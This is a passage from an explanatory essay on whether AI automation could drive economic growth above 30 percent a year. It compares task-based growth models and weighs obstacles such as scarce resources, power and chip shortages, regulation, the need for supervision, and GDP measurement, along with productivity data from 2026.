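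Y = A [f (I/f)^ρ]^(1/ρ) = A I f^((1−ρ)/ρ)

so it rises by the factor f^((1−ρ)/ρ). If people keep a tenth of the tasks and ρ is −1, the exponent is −2 and output rises 100-fold. If they keep a quarter and ρ is −2, the exponent is −1.5 and output rises eightfold.

Economists call this a *level effect*, because output rises once and growth then returns to its old rate. Whether growth is explosive in the meantime depends on how long the rise takes. The table gives the average annual growth that would come from the rise alone.

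| Tasks left to people | ρ | Total rise in output | Growth if it takes 10 years | 20 years | 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1 | 100-fold | 58% | 26% | 12% |
| 25% | −2 | 8-fold | 23% | 11% | 5% |

Growth averages more than 30 percent a year only if the rise takes less than about 17 years in the first case, or less than eight in the second. Erdil and Besiroglu round the eightfold rise up to tenfold and write that it would be explosive if it took less than a decade. A decade is slightly too long for growth to average above 30 percent, although growth could still pass that rate in individual years. Elsewhere in the paper, they accept that a combination like the second could plausibly prevent explosive growth.

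They consider this argument weaker than their others, partly because it assumes that machines can do unlimited amounts of the automated tasks. If AI instead adds only nine times the original input to each task it can do, output in the first case rises about ninefold, not 100-fold. In 2023 they estimated that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million simulated workers, a small fraction of the human workforce. The economy would therefore have to build many more machines before it got close to the full effect.

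They also have no good estimate of f. Their calculations of what a digital worker would cost suggest that people would keep few tasks, but they see nothing in the level-effect argument itself that implies that f is below 25 percent.

### Why most of the growth would come late

Even if the total rise is large, little of it may come early. Suppose machines take over 1 percent of the original tasks each year and do 100 times as much of each task as people did. For simplicity, the workers they replace do not move to other tasks, and ρ is −1.

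| Years | Share automated by the end | Output by the end (start = 1) | Average growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 50% | 2.0 | 1.4% |
| 51–80 | 80% | 4.8 | 3.0% |
| 81–90 | 90% | 9.2 | 6.7% |
| 91–100 | 100% | 100 | 27% |

At the start, people do 100 tasks that hold output back, so automating one removes only a hundredth of the limit, compared with a tenth when ten are left. In the final year, output doubles. If tasks are even harder to substitute for one another, growth comes later. With ρ at −5, output would be only 1.6 times its starting level after 90 years.

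Erdil and Besiroglu use this pattern to argue that slow automation would not prevent explosive growth as long as machines eventually did everything. They think the transition could take 30 to 40 years at the slowest. But if people kept doing the last tenth of the tasks forever, the economy in the example would stop at the third row, and growth would never exceed about 9 percent.

The late surge also depends on automating the same *number* of tasks each year. If machines take over a constant *fraction* of the remaining tasks, growth can be steady, as in the simulation by Aghion and colleagues. Jones and Tonetti's figures for US business fit this second pattern better. The automated share rose by 0.9 percentage points a year from 1950 to 1975 and by 0.4 from 2000 to 2023, but machines always took over 1.6 to 1.9 percent of the remaining tasks each year. So past automation shows no sign of an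 approaching surge, though AI could change the pattern.

### Can workers move to the tasks that remain?

Most of the gap between the two sets of results comes from whether the workers and equipment that automation frees move to the remaining tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that all of them do, while Jones and Tonetti leave this reallocation out of their example of cognitive work. Without it, output rises only by the factor f^(1/ρ). The 100-fold rise shrinks to tenfold and the eightfold rise to a doubling, which over 20 years would add 3.5 percent a year to growth. Erdil and Besiroglu give this smaller factor as a minimum.

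The result for cognitive work also depends on what the replaced workers do next. If they did no other work, output would rise by 19 percent. If they all moved to the remaining human jobs, doubling the labour there, it would rise by 48 percent. If equipment could move as freely as people, the increase would be 78 percent.

Neither extreme is realistic. Some accountants could become electricians or nurses, but the training takes years, and an office tower cannot become a power station. Over several decades, young people can choose different careers and firms can invest in different equipment. Labour took most of a century to move out of farming. But for a level effect to produce explosive growth, the whole change must happen within a decade or two, and free movement is least plausible over so short a period. Machines could make up for some of this by training people faster or doing part of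 the remaining work, but then the work left to people would shrink as well.

### How easily can one task replace another?

Erdil and Besiroglu take their values of ρ from research on capital and labour. They report estimates of σ between 0.45 and 0.87, which correspond to a ρ between about −1.2 and −0.14. They write that ρ would have to be below about −2 to prevent a massive rise in output, and that this may be outside the plausible range.

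Jones and Tonetti explain why that research may not apply to tasks. When wages rise, firms use more of what machines already produce, but they also give machines tasks that people used to do. Estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour include both responses. The elasticity between tasks includes only the first, so it must be lower. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3, citing a review by Sebastian Gechert and colleagues that found an average of 0.3 across many studies even for capital and labour. A σ of 0.3 means a ρ of −2.3, which is beyond the point where Erdil and Besiroglu expect the gains to be limited.

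The table shows how much output rises at different elasticities when people keep a tenth of the tasks and machines do the rest in unlimited quantity.

| σ | ρ | Rise if freed inputs move | Rise if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.4 | 2,150-fold | 215-fold |
| 0.5 | −1 | 100-fold | 10-fold |
| 0.3 | −2.3 | 27-fold | 2.7-fold |
| 0.2 | −4 | 18-fold | 1.8-fold |

Jones and Tonetti are right that the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) should be lower, but a low elasticity does not by itself rule out explosive growth. With σ at 0.3, output would still rise 27-fold within ten years, an average of 39 percent a year. If freed workers and equipment could not move to other tasks, growth would average about 10 percent a year.

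### What past automation contributed

Jones and Tonetti's main evidence that weak links have mattered comes from US productivity data. In their model, a firm gives a task to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as a person. The switch adds nothing to productivity at first because the two cost the same at that moment. Productivity gains come later, if the machine keeps improving faster than the person would have.

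To measure this gain, they first calculate that labour's effective productivity in private business grew by 2.3 percent a year from 1950 to 2023. Automation concentrates people on fewer tasks. With σ at 0.3 and 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks automated each year, this alone would raise that productivity by about 2.4 percent a year, leaving roughly nothing for people getting better at their tasks or for any other source of productivity (the official data already exclude gains from education). Yet total factor productivity grew by 1.2 percent a year. Machines' tasks received only about 35 percent of income, so machines must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people to explain that growth.

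This is a minimum only if the newly automated tasks used at least as much labour, on average, as the tasks left to people. Jones and Tonetti defend the assumption with *Moravec's paradox*, the observation that work that is hard for people, such as long calculations, is often easy for machines, and work that is easy for people, such as walking, is often hard for machines. If so, firms will tend to start by automating the tasks that take people the most time.

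The result is more fragile than that assumption makes it seem, because it depends on ChatGPT's estimates of how much firms had automated. If firms actually automated half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

They also calculate that if firms had given machines no new tasks after 1950, but machines had kept improving at the same rate, at least 87 percent of the growth in private business productivity would have disappeared. Better machines would have made the output of already automated tasks so cheap that capital's share of income fell almost to zero, while the other tasks held the economy back. In reality, companies would have done less to improve machines that they could not put to new uses, so the calculation cannot show exactly how much growth depended on giving machines new tasks.

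Even so, this result supports both sides. It supports the view that rapid progress on a fixed set of tasks does little for growth. It also implies that most growth came from giving machines more tasks, so automating tasks much faster could have a large effect.

### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti simulate the future feedback between new ideas and automation. They set β at 3 and assume that people get 0.5 percent better at their tasks each year.

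In the first scenario, AI continues the historical pattern of private business, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth in income per person rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075. In 2060, incomes are 13 percent higher than they would be with steady growth.

In the second scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, with a gap of 9.5 points. Growth passes 6 percent in 2030 and approaches 10 percent in 2040. In a later version of the model, shown in Jones's slides from May, growth reaches 7.3 percent in 2030 and 13 percent in 2040.

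Long-run growth depends on the last few tasks. If people always keep 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve. If machines can take over every task, growth explodes. In the baseline case, the share left to people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Growth then explodes in the computer scenario, and income becomes infinite before 2060. In the business scenario, growth climbs slowly towards 19 percent a year if population keeps growing by 1 percent a year. The three paths in the business scenario are almost identical for the next 75 years, so no one could tell from data in that period which one the economy was on.

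The simulation of the computer scenario begins in 2020 with growth already at 4.2 percent, about twice the usual US rate. The economy has not followed that path, so 2040 is better understood as 20 years after such a speedup begins.

Jones and Tonetti have forecast a slow start in each draft, but their long-run forecast has changed. In the January 2026 version, they found that machines improved at least 5 points faster than people, that incomes would be 19 percent higher in 2060, and that the feedback was strong enough for growth to explode. By March, the gap was at least 3 points, the income gain was 13 percent, and the feedback in the business scenario was just too weak for an explosion. They had warned in the January draft that the numbers would change, and called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in the results.

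### Why the forecasts differ so much

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones thinks it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will accelerate growth once most weak links are gone. He warns that the risks could come before the gains, because damaging a single essential link can do great harm.

Conversable Economist, a blog by the managing editor of the journal that published the essay, concludes more definitely that there are strong reasons to expect modest effects for a decade or two. In one of the essay's illustrations, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which the essay counts as half of the economy's inputs, and output rises by 19 percent. The formula gives that result if σ is 0.2 and the replaced workers do nothing else. If everything that AI freed could move to the remaining tasks, output would rise by about 138 percent. So the gain in this illustration is modest only if few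 of the replaced workers find other productive work.

In the blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor instead disputes the pace of automation, forecasting growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario. Bayesian Investor accepts that the elasticity matters while people do essential work, but points out that it stops limiting the gains from replacing labour once machines can do all of that work. This is also true in Jones and Tonetti's own model.

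One argument for such fast automation is that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI. Another is that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete has been rising quickly, a trend the blogger expects to carry over to physical work. On this view, robots will be able to do general labour about as well as a typical person by around 2030, and things like energy will limit growth after that.

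The first point is a good reason not to assume that automation will continue at its historical pace. The second is much less certain. The evidence on task length comes mainly from work done on computers, so it does not show how soon a robot could rewire an old building or look after a confused patient at night. Jones and Tonetti include both among their examples of work that people seem likely to keep for at least several decades. Jones's slides also mention driverless cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after DARPA, a US defence research agency, held a contest for them in 2005. This example shows that the last part of a task can take much longer to automate than the first, though one slow technology cannot establish how long others will take.

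*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the divide largely to the weight that economists give to bottlenecks. The calculations here suggest a more specific disagreement about how fast machines will take over the remaining tasks and whether people can move to the others. If the two sides disagree about these points, they can reach opposite conclusions even with the same production function and the same σ.

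### What would tell the two sides apart?

Economic growth would be a late and unreliable test, because most of the acceleration may come near the end. The share of remaining tasks that firms automate each year should give an earlier signal. With σ at 0.3, automating 1.7 percent of them a year contributes about 2.4 points of growth. For automation alone to produce 30 percent growth, firms would have to automate about 17 percent of the remaining tasks every year, which would halve the work left to people in less than four years. Investment in machines would also have to keep up.

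These rates would soon lead to very different economies. People did about 19 percent of the tasks in US business in 2023, on Jones and Tonetti's measure. By 2033 they would do about 16 percent if automation continued at its historical pace, 12 or 13 percent at the pace of the computer industry, and 3 percent at the pace needed for explosive growth. If Bayesian Investor is right about robots, the share could be close to zero. Researchers would need a better measure than ChatGPT's estimates to tell 16 percent from 12, but even a rough one should be enough to tell 16 from 3. The measure would have to count only tasks that machines do without people, including physical work.

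Two other measurements could show how large the gains from automation are likely to be. The first is the share of the economy's income that AI earns. If that share rises even as AI gets much cheaper, then either machines are taking over new tasks quickly or tasks are easier to substitute than Jones and Tonetti assume. Researchers should measure this income rather than what companies spend on building AI, because an investment boom can raise spending long before it produces any income. The second is what happens to the people whose work AI replaces. If they move into care, construction and repair, and output there rises, the larger level effect becomes more plausible. If many of them stop working or cannot retrain, the smaller one is a better guide.

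## Could resources, regulation or delay keep growth below 30 percent a year?

Even if machines could do every task, an economy would still need land, energy and time to build things. Governments might also restrict what machines do, and customers might prefer human workers. We can estimate how much growth most of these obstacles would still allow.

### Land and energy

Trammell and Korinek add a third input to production that nobody can increase. They call it land, W, though it stands for all natural resources:

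Y = A F(K, L)^α W^(1−α)

F combines machines and people, and α is again the exponent on everything that can be accumulated. With fully automated production, long-run growth follows Zeira's formula, with land in place of labour and g as the growth rate of technology:

g_Y = g/(1 − α)

With α at one third, as today, the multiplier on technical progress is 1.5. If machines replace workers and resources earn 5 percent of income, α is 0.95 and the multiplier is 20. Technical progress of 1 percent a year would then support growth of 20 percent a year instead of 1.5 percent. Growth of 30 percent would require technical progress of 1.5 percent a year, or 3 percent if resources have a weight of one tenth, as Roodman assumes.

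The formula gives only the eventual growth rate, which the economy may approach very slowly. If technology improved by 1 percent a year, and machines, saving and depreciation were the same as in the earlier worked example, output would grow by about 6 percent a year at first, 9 percent after 50 years and 13 percent after a century. Explosive growth this century would therefore require faster technical progress or more productive machines.

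Erdil and Besiroglu also ask how much more land and energy people could physically use. Buildings and cities cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, so the built area could grow about 67-fold. They estimate that sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times the energy people use; Trammell and Korinek estimate more than five thousand times. If output needed land and energy in fixed proportions, land would run out first, after 16 years of 30 percent growth. Taller buildings would lengthen that period, and keeping farms and forests would shorten it.

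Metals look less restrictive. Trammell and Korinek note that the rare earths used in electronics occur at low concentrations throughout the Earth's crust, so the main requirement is enough energy to mine and refine them. The laws of physics are even less restrictive. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that they would allow enough computing on Earth to run 10^17 virtual workers, about ten million times the human population.

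### If machines cannot make up for scarce resources

The multiplier of 20 depends on the Cobb-Douglas form. Trammell and Korinek also consider a case less favorable to growth, in which resources and other inputs are complements and scarce resources eventually hold growth back. How much output can grow before then depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose resources start at 5 percent of income and neither their supply nor the efficiency of their use increases. With σ at 0.8, unlimited machines could raise output 160,000-fold. With σ at 0.5, they could raise it 20-fold, enough for 11 years of growth at 30 percent. With σ at 0.3, they could raise it less than fourfold, enough for five years.

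Trammell and Korinek cite research finding that this elasticity is far below 1 over short periods but considerably higher over long ones. The long-run estimates are reassuring for an economy that doubles every 23 years, but one that doubled every 2.6 years would have much less time to redesign its equipment, so the low short-run estimates may be the relevant ones. The small resource share is also weaker evidence than it seems. Trammell and Korinek suggest that it has stayed small only because technology kept making better use of resources, and this happened while the economy grew by a few percent a year.

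Erdil and Besiroglu use history to estimate the risk of unforeseen bottlenecks. The growth rate has risen about 30-fold since the early days of farming, or one and a half tenfold increases, and the one serious bottleneck in that time was the end of rapid population growth. A standard rule for estimating the chance of rare events then gives a 40 percent chance that another would appear before the growth rate rises tenfold again. They settle on a substantially lower figure, partly because cheap digital workers could produce a burst of growth anyway. An estimate based on one past bottleneck cannot be precise, but it is a useful reminder to allow for bottlenecks that nobody has yet identified.

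### Power and chips in 2026

AI's growth is already running into shortages. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) projects that data centres will use 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from 485 in 2025. That is growth of 14 percent a year and would bring data centres to only about 3 percent of world electricity demand. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) explains that the agency kept this projection close to its 2025 forecast, despite the boom in AI investment, because of bottlenecks in energy and technology supply chains.

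Arshad (2026), in *A ‘mismatch in timing’*, reports figures from the insurance broker Howden showing that the power supplied to data centres in the United States has grown by an average of 19 percent a year since 2000, while grid capacity has grown by 2 percent a year. But the country is not short of energy. Gillett (2026), in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, blames the queue to connect new power plants and data centres to the grid. The median wait for a power plant rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023.

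Equipment and skills are scarce too. *The IEA Weighs in*, a summary of the agency's report, gives waiting times of two to three years for transformers, five years for gas turbines and one to two years for advanced memory chips. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* describes factories for advanced chips as the main limit on how much computing the largest companies can install. *Power shortages slow AI data-center builds as Delta expands HVDC, SOFC* (Tu, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the chairman of Delta Electronics, a Taiwanese supplier of power equipment, also blamed a lack of technicians trained in high-voltage direct current.

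These shortages arise because factories, power lines and training take years, and because manufacturers hesitate to expand for a boom that may not last, rather than from a lack of sunlight, metal or land. US utilities also had about 25 years of almost flat demand, so 2 percent a year is a poor guide to how fast a grid could grow if necessary. Still, if electricity supply grew by 3 percent a year and output by 30 percent, the electricity needed per unit of output would have to fall by 21 percent every year. Steelworks and lorries are unlikely to manage that, although AI itself may, since the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* describes the energy needed per AI task as falling at a rate unprecedented in the history of energy.

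### How fast can an economy build?

Erdil and Besiroglu model construction delays by letting investment adjust only gradually to the amount people save. If T is the average delay in years and G is the growth rate without any delay, actual growth g satisfies

g (1 + gT) = G

The table applies this formula to several delays.

| Average delay | Growth if it would be 30% without delay | Growth without delay needed to reach 30% |
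|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 24% | 39% |
| 2 years | 21% | 48% |
| 5 years | 16% | 75% |
| 10 years | 13% | 120% |

Delay slows growth but never stops it. Erdil and Besiroglu ignore this effect, which is fair if growth would otherwise be far above 30 percent, but in their own example of cheap digital workers, it only just reaches that rate. Delay also matters more as growth gets faster. Once growth is high, the growth rate without delay must rise almost fourfold to double the rate with delay, so delay would slow the hyperbolic growth that other models predict.

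A long transition to full automation could also keep growth below 30 percent a year. If output rose ten-thousandfold at a steady rate over 80 years, it would grow by only 12 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu think such a long transition is implausible because computing and software improve too quickly.

China's economy grew nearly 10 percent a year on average and, according to Erdil and Besiroglu, about 15 percent at its peak. They argue that AI would only have to help double that peak rate to reach 30 percent. Samuel Hammond, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), replies that China started from a low base. A passenger can survive accelerating from 0 to 60 miles an hour in four seconds, but going from 60 to 600 in the same time could be fatal. China's record is poor evidence of how fast a leading economy can invent, but it is better evidence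 of how fast people can build, since building a power station takes much the same work whoever designed it first.

Davidson adds that complex systems can grow very fast, since some businesses grow by 30 percent a year under human management and bacteria can double in ten minutes. But a growing business hires workers and buys parts from the rest of the economy, which the whole economy cannot do. Bacteria in a laboratory have everything they need nearby.

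A stronger point is that rapid growth in one country could be enough to push world growth above 30 percent. If a country with a fifth of world output grew by 40 percent a year while the rest grew by 3 percent, this would happen after about eight years. Davidson puts the chance that some bottleneck prevents 30 percent growth at less than half, but admits having spent very little time on the question.

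### Would governments allow it?

Erdil and Besiroglu describe three ways governments could slow AI. They could restrict the largest training runs, which need so much computing equipment that they are hard to hide. They could forbid AI to work without human supervision in places such as courts and hospitals. They could also interpret copyright law so strictly that developers lose much of their training data.

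A limit on training computation would weaken over time. Studies of image recognition found that the computation needed for a given result halves every 9 to 16 months. At those rates, after ten years a developer could train a system within the limit that would have needed 180 to 10,000 times as much computation at the start. Cheaper chips would also let more people train such systems, so enforcement would require increasing surveillance.

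Erdil and Besiroglu therefore expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control more than the regulation of nuclear power. Safety rules have held back nuclear power in many countries, which could turn to other sources of electricity. Arms control has been only partly successful because a country that gives up nuclear weapons may be vulnerable to one that keeps them. They think AI would bring a military advantage similar to that of nuclear weapons, and far greater economic gains than nuclear power. They also point to Britain, which tried to keep its industrial technology to itself by banning skilled workers from emigrating and machinery from being exported. Smugglers took out machines, blueprints and workers anyway from the 1780s to the 1840s, and Britain eventually gave up the bans.

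The British example shows how hard it is to stop other countries from using a technology. It is weak evidence on whether a country can restrict a technology at home, which is what matters for hospitals, courts and building sites. Nuclear power seems a closer comparison there, because the people burdened by a project can often block it. According to Arshad, US voters rejected data centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on 3 November 2026. Arshad also cites a study of four power grids in which data centres paid only 38 percent of the infrastructure costs that their growth caused in 2025. Some states now require data centres to supply their own power. Local votes can move construction elsewhere without reducing the total, but they show that opposition can form long before growth approaches 30 percent.

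Hammond argues that existing institutions could not cope with explosive growth, so anyone who forecasts it is also forecasting large violations of property rights and a change of regime. For example, 30 percent growth would leave little time for planning hearings or environmental reviews. Some governments might give these up for a tenfold rise in income, but they would have to do so before the gains arrived.

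### Systems that need supervision

Unreliable AI could slow growth even without regulation. If a system's mistakes cost its owner more than its work earns, the owner will not use it, so there would be no need for a treaty that some countries could gain by breaking. Erdil and Besiroglu mention language models that cite papers that do not exist. If developers cannot eliminate such errors, people will have to check the work wherever facts matter. Developers who fear what AI could do might also make it less independent, which would leave the important decisions to people.

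In the growth models, supervision is a task that machines cannot take over, and its effect on growth depends on how much human time it requires. If every digital worker needed one hour of human attention a week, a person who spent a 40-hour week only on supervision could oversee 40 of them. Starting from one digital worker per person, growth of 30 percent a year in their number would use up all the available attention in 14 years. To sustain that growth afterward, the time each digital worker needs would have to fall by 23 percent a year.

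Erdil and Besiroglu think supervision and similar roles would probably leave people with too few tasks to prevent explosive growth. But they concede that the need for such roles makes it more plausible that people would keep a quarter of all tasks, which would damage the case for explosive growth.

### Work that people want from people

Some services may be valuable only because a person provides them. Computers play better chess than any human, but people still pay to watch human tournaments. Patients may likewise want a human therapist, and parents may want a human teacher.

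Erdil and Besiroglu guess that 5 to 10 percent of today's tasks are of this kind and that σ between the things consumers buy is about 0.7. By the same arithmetic as for unautomated tasks, output could then still rise a thousandfold or more. They add that energy use, chip production and military strength could still grow explosively even if such preferences held back the value of output. That may matter more for many purposes, but they concede that economic growth itself would not be explosive in that case.

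Their estimate also assumes that the share of such tasks stays the same as people get richer. Hammond gives a reason to doubt this. Machines can already pour coffee, yet a barista in Washington earned about $17 an hour in 2023, compared with an average wage of $2 to $3 in India. High-income customers choose to pay for a person. If people who are ten times richer want many more such services, the share could rise well above 10 percent, and much less growth would be possible.

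Hammond also doubts that people could consume so much. A day has only 24 hours, and a collector who owns hundreds of cars cannot drive them all, so the cars are closer to savings than to consumption. If owners of capital spent all their income on more capital, Hammond expects the result to resemble China's empty cities. But building a factory adds to measured output whether or not anyone later wants its products, and governments and companies buy things too. Limits on consumption would therefore slow growth only once investors stopped expecting a return, perhaps after many years of rapid building.

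### Would GDP show it?

An economy might change enormously without the official figures showing it, because statisticians take years to include new products such as electric cars, and their methods may miss short bursts of growth. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that early GDP estimates in the large rich economies do not differ systematically from the later, more complete ones. But both estimates use much the same methods, so if those methods undervalue new products, the later estimates will be too low as well.

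Their evidence on free products is more direct. One study found that counting free online content would have raised measured US growth by about 0.03 percentage points a year between 1995 and 2014, when growth averaged 2.5 percent. Other studies found somewhat larger but still small effects. An error of this size could not hide growth of 30 percent, though AI might create more free or entirely new products than the internet did.

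Hammond uses an extreme example to raise a more basic problem, that measured output could fall while people felt richer. If people could live in virtual worlds, they could own a thousand virtual cars for the price of the electricity, and production of real cars would collapse. The example is remote, but together with Trammell's point about new goods it shows that 30 percent GDP growth is not quite the same as living standards improving ten times faster.

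### How likely is each obstacle?

Erdil and Besiroglu rate how likely each of their nine objections is to prevent explosive growth, assuming that AI can do most or all tasks. "Unlikely" means a probability of 10 to 33 percent, and "very unlikely" 1 to 10 percent.

| Objection | Rating |
|---|---|
| Regulation | Unlikely |
| Land, energy and other inputs that cannot be accumulated quickly | Unlikely |
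| Slow automation | Unlikely |
| Unreliable or unsafe AI | Unlikely |
| GDP fails to register the growth | Unlikely |
| Research is harder than expected | Very unlikely |
| Preference for human work | Very unlikely |
| Earlier technologies did not accelerate growth | Very unlikely |
| Fundamental physical limits | Very unlikely |

Any one of these objections, if correct, would prevent explosive growth, so their small probabilities add up. If "unlikely" means 20 percent, "very unlikely" means 5 percent and the objections are independent, the chance that none of them prevents explosive growth is 27 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu are more optimistic. If AI can do nearly all work, they consider explosive growth this century "about as likely as not", which they define as 33 to 66 percent.

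They justify the difference by arguing that the objections share causes. Several require σ to be low, so they will tend to be right or wrong together. Even more depend on how powerful machine intelligence is. If millions of virtual workers can solve most problems, they will find ways around shortages of land, energy and data, and the gains will make regulation harder to sustain. If the objections overlapped completely, the chance that none of them applies would be 80 percent instead of 27 percent.

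The overlap is plausible, but nobody has measured it, and it accounts for much of the difference between roughly a one-in-four chance and a one-in-two chance. Some connections may also work the other way, because more powerful AI would be better at removing bottlenecks but could also frighten voters and governments into stricter rules.

### Is the whole method wrong?

Hammond doubts that growth models can answer the question. In the AK model, growth fades if the exponent on capital is slightly below 1 and reaches infinity if it is slightly above. Hammond considers forecasts of explosive growth a trivial consequence of this sensitivity. The criticism holds for the AK model but is weaker for the model that includes research, where growth accelerates at any exponent above 0.68. Hammond replies that this threshold assumes λ/β stays at 0.32 for ever, while the true return to research will probably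 fall towards zero unless there is a major breakthrough.

Another criticism is that increasing returns in one firm or industry need not mean increasing returns in the whole economy. A pizzeria may become more efficient as it grows, but customers eventually have enough pizza and want hamburgers, and ideas for making pizza do little to help make hamburgers. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts based on the fastest-improving industries. It is a weaker objection to the estimate of 0.32, which comes from data on the whole US economy and so already includes any effect of these shifts in demand.

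Hammond also cites work by the economist Thomas Philippon, who found that productivity has grown by roughly constant amounts rather than constant percentages, with rare jumps when a technology such as electricity spreads. US productivity shows only one such jump in 130 years, around 1930. If he is right, a large increase in research effort has produced only steady absolute gains, and millions of virtual researchers might add less than the semi-endogenous model implies. But his data come from a period when people did the research, so they cannot show what would happen if the number of researchers could grow with output.

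Hammond still expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, before the economy settles at a very high standard of living. Hammond and Erdil and Besiroglu disagree partly about duration. Hammond cannot imagine growth of 30 percent "on a sustained basis", but a single year at that rate would meet Erdil and Besiroglu's definition.

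## What do the data and the forecasts say so far?

If AI were about to speed up growth, economic statistics might already contain signs of it. Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, derived such signs from growth theory and looked for them in US data. Nordhaus defines a singularity as growth above 20 percent a year, a lower threshold than Davidson's 30 percent.

The signs come from a model with two inputs. Labour is fixed or grows slowly, while information capital, such as computers and software, improves quickly. The outcome depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between them. If σ is below 1, information capital becomes so cheap that its share of income shrinks towards zero, and output per person eventually stops growing. If σ is above 1, the share of this fast-improving input rises towards 100 percent, so growth rises without limit. In one simulation,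 with σ at 1.25, a constant workforce and capital that becomes 10 percent more productive every year, growth takes off after about 70 years.

| What to look at | Sign of an approaching acceleration | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution between capital and labour | σ above 1 | About 1, so ambiguous |
| Productivity | Growth speeding up | Slower growth since 1970; 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 |
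| Capital's share of income | Rising | Up by about half a point a year since 2000 |
| Capital relative to output | Rising faster and faster | Falling slowly since 1960 |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rising towards 100% | Rising slowly |
| Productivity outside the computer industries | Speeding up | No broad increase |

The last test deals with the possibility that statisticians fail to record how much computers have improved. If so, the industries that use computers would seem to produce more and more from the same inputs, and their measured productivity would grow faster.

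Only the tests of capital's share of income and information capital's share of the capital stock were positive for a singularity, and both shares were rising slowly. In the simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year about when capital's share of income passes 80 percent. At its pace since 2000, the actual share would reach 80 percent around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to reach 80 percent of the capital stock. Even these results may be too favourable to a singularity, because part of the rise in capital's share may come from housing or from errors in measuring income. Computers and related equipment had also recently become a smaller part of the capital stock, while software and other intellectual property grew.

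Nordhaus also checked whether consumers shift their spending towards goods that get cheaper. Across 89 kinds of consumption since 1929, they tended to shift it away from those goods, which reduced growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year, a very small case of Baumol's cost disease. Even a shift towards those goods could have raised growth only to the rate of the fastest-improving industry, so it could not have made growth explode.

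### Growth and productivity in late 2026

Trammell and Korinek report that extending this analysis to 2025 does not change its conclusions. They also mention work by one of them on the supply chains for robots and computer equipment, which should change before the rest of the economy if machines are starting to build more machines with little human help. That work found little evidence of this either.

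Official figures for 2026 are slightly more consistent with an acceleration. The table shows growth in output per hour in US business outside farming, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

| Period | Growth in output per hour, a year |
|---|---|
| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
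| Third quarter of 2026 alone, at an annual rate | 4.9% |

Productivity growth has recovered from the weak years before 2020, but only to its post-war average. The quarterly figure of 4.9 percent is the highest since 2020, but single quarters are very noisy. The bureau's first estimate for the same quarter was 3.6 percent, and its *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gave a lower figure for the year. Output per hour also rises when companies buy more equipment of any kind, so we can't tell from these figures how much AI contributed.

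Productivity growth varies by sector. In manufacturing, output per hour fell by 0.1 percent over the year and has grown by only 0.3 percent a year since 2019. That is hard to reconcile with machines taking over the production of machines, at least in the United States, though many of the world's chips and robots are made elsewhere. At companies outside finance, output per hour rose by 5.0 percent over the year and profit per unit of output rose by 18.7 percent. These two figures are worth watching for signs of an acceleration, but one year of strong growth is not enough to establish a trend.

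Workers received 52.7 percent of output in the third quarter, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Nordhaus counts the other 47.3 percent as capital income. If capital's share keeps rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, his estimate of the pace since 2000, it will reach 80 percent around 2096, close to his original date. Labour's record low therefore looks like part of a slow trend that began long before current AI. Jones and Tonetti's figures show no sign of acceleration in computers' own share of income, which has fallen since the late 1990s.

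The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates tests of this kind every month. The lab grades the strength of the evidence from each of the six signs in the table, and follows several indicators so that no single one decides the result. It expects interest rates to rise greatly during a transition to AI-driven growth, because new machines would earn high returns in a highly automated economy and investors would compete for the money to build them. Interest rates depend partly on what investors expect, so they could move before output does. But they also rise for many other reasons, and the lab warns that signs consistent with an AI takeoff would not prove that one was coming.

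### Is AI research itself speeding up?

If AI automates research before it automates the rest of the economy, the earliest signs should appear in AI laboratories. Trammell and Korinek cite a 2024 study that found capital's share of spending on AI research was growing substantially and at an increasing pace. This is one of the patterns Nordhaus looked for, but the study covers only one small industry. The growing share may mean that computing is replacing researchers, or only that experiments on larger models cost more.

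In September 2025 Trammell and Korinek wrote that AI was starting to contribute to research. They treated a significant acceleration of AI's own development as a future possibility.

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI might be writing essentially all code within a year. Trammell and Korinek took this to mean that coding could be fully automated by 2026. Even if AI wrote all the code, research might not speed up much, because people might still have to decide what to build, check the results and wait for experiments to finish.

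To show that a feedback loop has begun, a laboratory would have to compare its progress with the research effort behind it and establish that AI supplied the additional effort. Faster progress alone would not be enough, because human discoveries or a sudden rise in computing power could also cause it.

### Why the warning could come late

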